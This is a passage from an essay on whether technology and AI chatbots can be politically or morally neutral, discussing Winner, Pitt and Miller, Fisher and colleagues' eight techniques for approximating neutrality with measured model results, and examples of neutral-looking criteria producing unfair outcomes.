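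One can object that the harvester had these effects only because of how farming in California worked. A cooperative of small growers might have bought one. Winner largely accepts this objection for the harvester and his similar examples, and says it is easy to imagine similar devices with very different political consequences. He makes a stronger claim about a few technologies, such as the atom bomb, which he thinks requires a rigid chain of command in any country.

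The harvester shows that a system can have non-neutral outcomes even if its makers have neutral aims, but it doesn't show that every system has non-neutral outcomes.

### Pitt: values belong to people

Few philosophers explicitly defend the view that technology is neutral. Heyndels calls Joseph Pitt the clear exception. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, an article that argues against him, reconstructs the case that Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”*, makes:

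1. If artefacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People can't do that.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt challenges his opponents to point to Moses's racism in a drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither number looks more like a human value than the other. He also notes that a university's president, football players and students may see different values in its stadium.

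Miller rejects both premises. Values can be present without being obvious. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from sleeping on it, even though most passers-by never notice. The values are also often identifiable. If a feature such as the bars serves a purpose that involves values, and there is no other reasonable explanation for it, Miller thinks we may say that the artefact embodies those values.

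Values are easier to find in a chatbot's instructions than in a bridge. In its published prompt, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which is an explicit preference. Pitt could reply that the preference belongs to xAI and that Grok has none. That may be true, and it usefully keeps the responsibility with the company. But a user who gets a slanted answer is just as badly off whether the values behind it are xAI's or Grok's.

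The comparison with simple tools also works badly for generative models. A knife does nothing until someone decides what to cut, but an image model asked for "a doctor" adds an age, a sex and a skin colour that the user never mentioned. Even if Pitt is right that objects hold no values, the makers' choices may still reflect values, and the results may still treat people unequally.

### Why political neutrality might be impossible

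Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that it is impossible in theory and in practice. They give four theoretical reasons.

- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger.
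- Nobody can fully confirm that a system is neutral in its aims or its effects.

The appeal to tolerance rules out a value-free system but not an impartial one. A referee who believes in fair play can still be neutral between the teams. The point about moderates is a good objection to a chatbot that always takes the middle position, but not to one that explains each side's case equally well and takes no position, unless that choice itself counts as taking a side. The claim about inaction concerns outcomes. The difficulty of confirming neutrality limits what we can know, so a system could be neutral even if no one could prove it.

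The practical arguments against neutrality are that training data and human ratings contain biases, and that models generate answers partly at random. A model could be balanced on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer. These problems make perfect neutrality of treatment very unlikely, but a company can reduce the number of slanted answers, and outsiders can count them.

Fisher and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the reasons for a policy don't assume that one way of life is better than another. They also quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Most of the paper is therefore about how to get closer to neutrality.

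### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

The proposals apply to a single answer, to one system's behaviour as a whole, or to all the AI systems that people can use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users may be confused or take a fact as an endorsement |
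| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer carries a label | The answer can still persuade people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Users get consistent answers, whoever they are and whichever side they ask about | The answers can't suit individual users |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | Users hear fewer opposing views |
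| System | System transparency | The company discloses the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different leanings | Users may be confused, and some systems may be unsafe |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality does best, failing only on user control. It is also the closest to what companies measure when they test for even-handedness and, like those tests, it allows one-sided answers as long as both sides get them.

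Reflective neutrality is the hardest kind to recognise as neutral. A Dutch student and an Indonesian student who asked about the war of 1945 to 1949 might each receive their own country's version. The system would favour neither country overall, but neither student would learn what the other side thinks. Neutrality through diversity has a similar weakness if people only use systems that match their views, and it requires companies to disclose how their systems lean.

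The right technique depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues want a system to answer plainly when someone asks where to vote, and to give several views when someone asks about a disputed policy. A company could write such rules in advance, which would make them easy to inspect. It could instead let users' preferences shape the rules, which would adapt better but could favour the majority. The researchers also propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings on economic and social issues, with separate versions for different countries.

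The team tested models that are now old. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. For statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the team wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time. Deciding that human rights need no opposing view is a value judgement, though an understandable one, so even a good approximation of neutrality depends on first deciding where neutrality applies. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers only 75% of the time.

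### If it is true of everything

Pitt further objected, using Rudner's argument, that if all human decisions involve values, then so do all decisions about technology, and being value-laden is nothing special to technology.

Miller replies that values built into technology outlast the people who put them there. New York's subway has many stairs and few lifts, and rebuilding it for disabled people would be nearly impossible, although designing it for them from the start would have been feasible. The argument applies less well to chatbots, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and often replaces a model within a year. It applies better to training datasets and machine-written catalogue entries, which other people may copy and keep using.

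The claim that no algorithm is neutral can be worth making even if it is true of every system. If a vendor says that its hiring software is objective because it is only mathematics, it is useful to reply that someone chose what the software should predict. But the same reply applies to the vendor's competitors, so it does not help a buyer choose between products. One product may treat applicants far more equally than another, and the buyer needs measurements to find out which.

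### From "made with choices" to "unfair"

People often use the claim that no algorithm is neutral to argue for a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. They reason roughly that people make choices when they build an algorithm and choices reflect values, so every algorithm is biased, and bias is unfair. The meaning of "biased" shifts during this argument from having a standpoint to wronging someone. Mitchell's use of the word makes the two meanings easier to confuse, because what he calls biases are necessary for learning anything at all.

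A museum's search page might sort photographs by date and put undated ones last. Someone chose that order based on a judgement about what visitors want. If the undated photographs are a random selection, the order is unfair to nobody. But if most of them come from one immigrant neighbourhood, whose families donated albums without captions, visitors will rarely see that neighbourhood. The code is the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the result is unfair just from knowing that someone made a choice.

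A system can be unfair even if nobody meant any harm and it never uses race, contrary to what people who defend algorithms argue. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law, told The Brussels Times that criteria can lead to discrimination "even if they appear neutral". If a government sets its software to look for fraud first in a poor neighbourhood, people there will face more inspections than people elsewhere, whatever the officials intended.
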